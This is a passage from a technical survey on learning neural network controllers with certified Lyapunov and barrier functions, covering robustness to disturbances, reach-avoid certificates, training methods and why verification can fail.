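The experiments also included runs of earlier methods, with five random seeds each. Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in only one of five runs for the pole on a cart. Region sizes are less directly comparable, because the earlier methods work in discrete time.

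### Disturbances and model errors

A system that wind keeps pushing will not settle at a point, so region stability is often the strongest property it can have. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum under two kinds of uncertainty. In one experiment, a disturbance added torque of up to 10% of the motor's maximum. In the other, the actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%.

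The search looks for combinations of state and disturbance that violate the conditions. One condition keeps the system in the region V ≤ ρ under every permitted disturbance. For the first experiment, another condition limits the total squared deviation from the equilibrium to 10,000 times the total squared disturbance, plus a constant that depends on the starting state. This limit is loose, since under the largest constant disturbance, 0.075 newton metres, it allows a long-run root-mean-square deviation of 100 · 0.075 = 7.5, in mixed units of radians and radians per second. The proof that the system never leaves the certified region is probably more useful.

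The table gives the certified area, with the verification time in brackets. The baseline uses linear matrix inequalities, a classical method that replaces each nonlinear function with quadratic limits.

| | Disturbance torque | Torque error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities, initial controller | 0.16 (2 s) | 0.80 (2 s) |
| α,β-CROWN, initial controller | 8.2 (9 min) | 6.0 (21 min) |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V only | 10.8 (33 min) | 7.1 (99 min) |
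| α,β-CROWN, after training V and the controller | 12.5 (26 min) | 8.1 (96 min) |

The largest area is 78 times the baseline's, but most of this gain comes from the verifier. α,β-CROWN certified 51 times the baseline area for the initial controller, and training multiplied that area by 1.5. With the trained V, a gradient search found violations only in regions larger than 13.1, so tighter bounds could add at most about 5% to the certified 12.5.

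*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows disturbances whose maximum size depends on the state. It uses bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives to speed up the proof, and tests the method on six simulated systems.

### Certificates for reaching and avoiding

The barrier inequalities that Yaghoubi's expert obeys address only safety, but a single function can certify a whole reach-avoid specification. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions, with numbers α > β and ε > 0:

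- V ≤ β at every state in X₀.
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε in one step from every state outside the target set where V ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and falls until the system reaches the target set T, so V cannot rise to α before then, and the system avoids the unsafe states. V is also bounded below, so it cannot fall forever, and the system must reach T. In the earlier example of the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.1, suppose X₀ is the interval from −1 to 1 and every state at least 2 away from zero is unsafe. Then V = x² satisfies the conditions with β = 1, α = 4 and ε = 0.0275. The conditions do not restrict V inside T, so proving that the system stays there also requires showing that the closed loop maps T into itself.

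To allow for model errors, Wang and colleagues require V to fall by ε even if the next state is off by up to δ in any direction. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, a fall of ε without errors guarantees a fall of at least ε − Lδ with them. The certificate therefore holds for any error smaller than ε/L. In the example, L is 2 for states between −1 and 1, so this rule allows errors up to about 0.014. Direct calculation shows that V still falls for any error below 0.05, so the rule can be quite cautious.

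They compared three ways of training for such errors. The first searches for the worst next state within the permitted error, the second requires the Lyapunov function to decrease by an extra Lδ, and the third penalises a large L. After each round of training, a verifier searches for counterexamples, and the process repeats until it finds none or 12 hours have passed.

| | Pendulum | Spacecraft docking |
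|---|---|---|
| Certified error, ordinary training | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Certified error, penalty on L | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |
| Size of error in the attack test | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Success under attack, ordinary training | 39% | 41% |
| Success under attack, penalty on L | 70% | 100% |
| Success under attack, trained on worst next states | 89% | 51% |

The improvement in certified error of up to 4.6 times reported in the abstract is the increase for the pendulum, where the new limit is 5.6 times the old one. The largest gain in success rate was in the docking task, where it rose to 2.4 times the baseline. Training on the worst next states was less reliable for errors outside the range used in training. With errors of 0.05 in the docking task, it succeeded in 17% of tests, compared with 34% for ordinary training and 83% for the penalty on L. Random errors of the same size caused no failures with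 any method, so a test with random noise alone would have missed these differences.

Zhou and colleagues keep the Lyapunov function and the barrier function separate, which helps with groups of robots. Each robot has its own pair of functions, and the conditions on that pair involve only the robot's neighbours. This lets Zhou and colleagues transfer controllers and certificates from a small group to a larger one with the same local structure.

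### When the search for a certificate fails

If a controller brings every trajectory into T and T maps into itself, a suitable V always exists. One choice is the number of steps left before the system enters T, which falls by 1 at every step outside T. But this function jumps between whole numbers, so a continuous network cannot reproduce it exactly. Training may not find a smoother alternative, so a failed search does not show that the controller is bad.

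When the search finds a state that breaks a condition, this V does not work with this controller. Simulating the closed loop from that state helps show which one is at fault. If the trajectory fails, the controller needs repair, but if it succeeds, V may be the only problem. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports a cart-pole experiment in which controllers trained with only the first stage passed the trajectory test in every run, yet the gradient search found violations of the condition on V in every run.

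The verifier can also fail to prove a condition that is true. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) describes a verifier that splits boxes until they reach a minimum size. If the condition is still unproven on a box of that size, the verifier reports the box's centre as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid function, but it never accepts an invalid one. Evaluating the condition at the reported state shows whether the violation is real. If it is not, the verifier may be able to prove the condition using smaller boxes.

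A successful proof covers only the certified region. In a magnetic levitation example in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the Lyapunov function V also decreases at many states outside that region. The system may well converge from some of these states, but the decrease there does not prove it, because the trajectory could move to a state where V increases.

A proof also depends on correct software. Yang and colleagues found that Wu and colleagues' verification code skipped parts of the box for an aircraft model with six state variables. After they corrected the code, the original training method no longer produced a certificate for that system.
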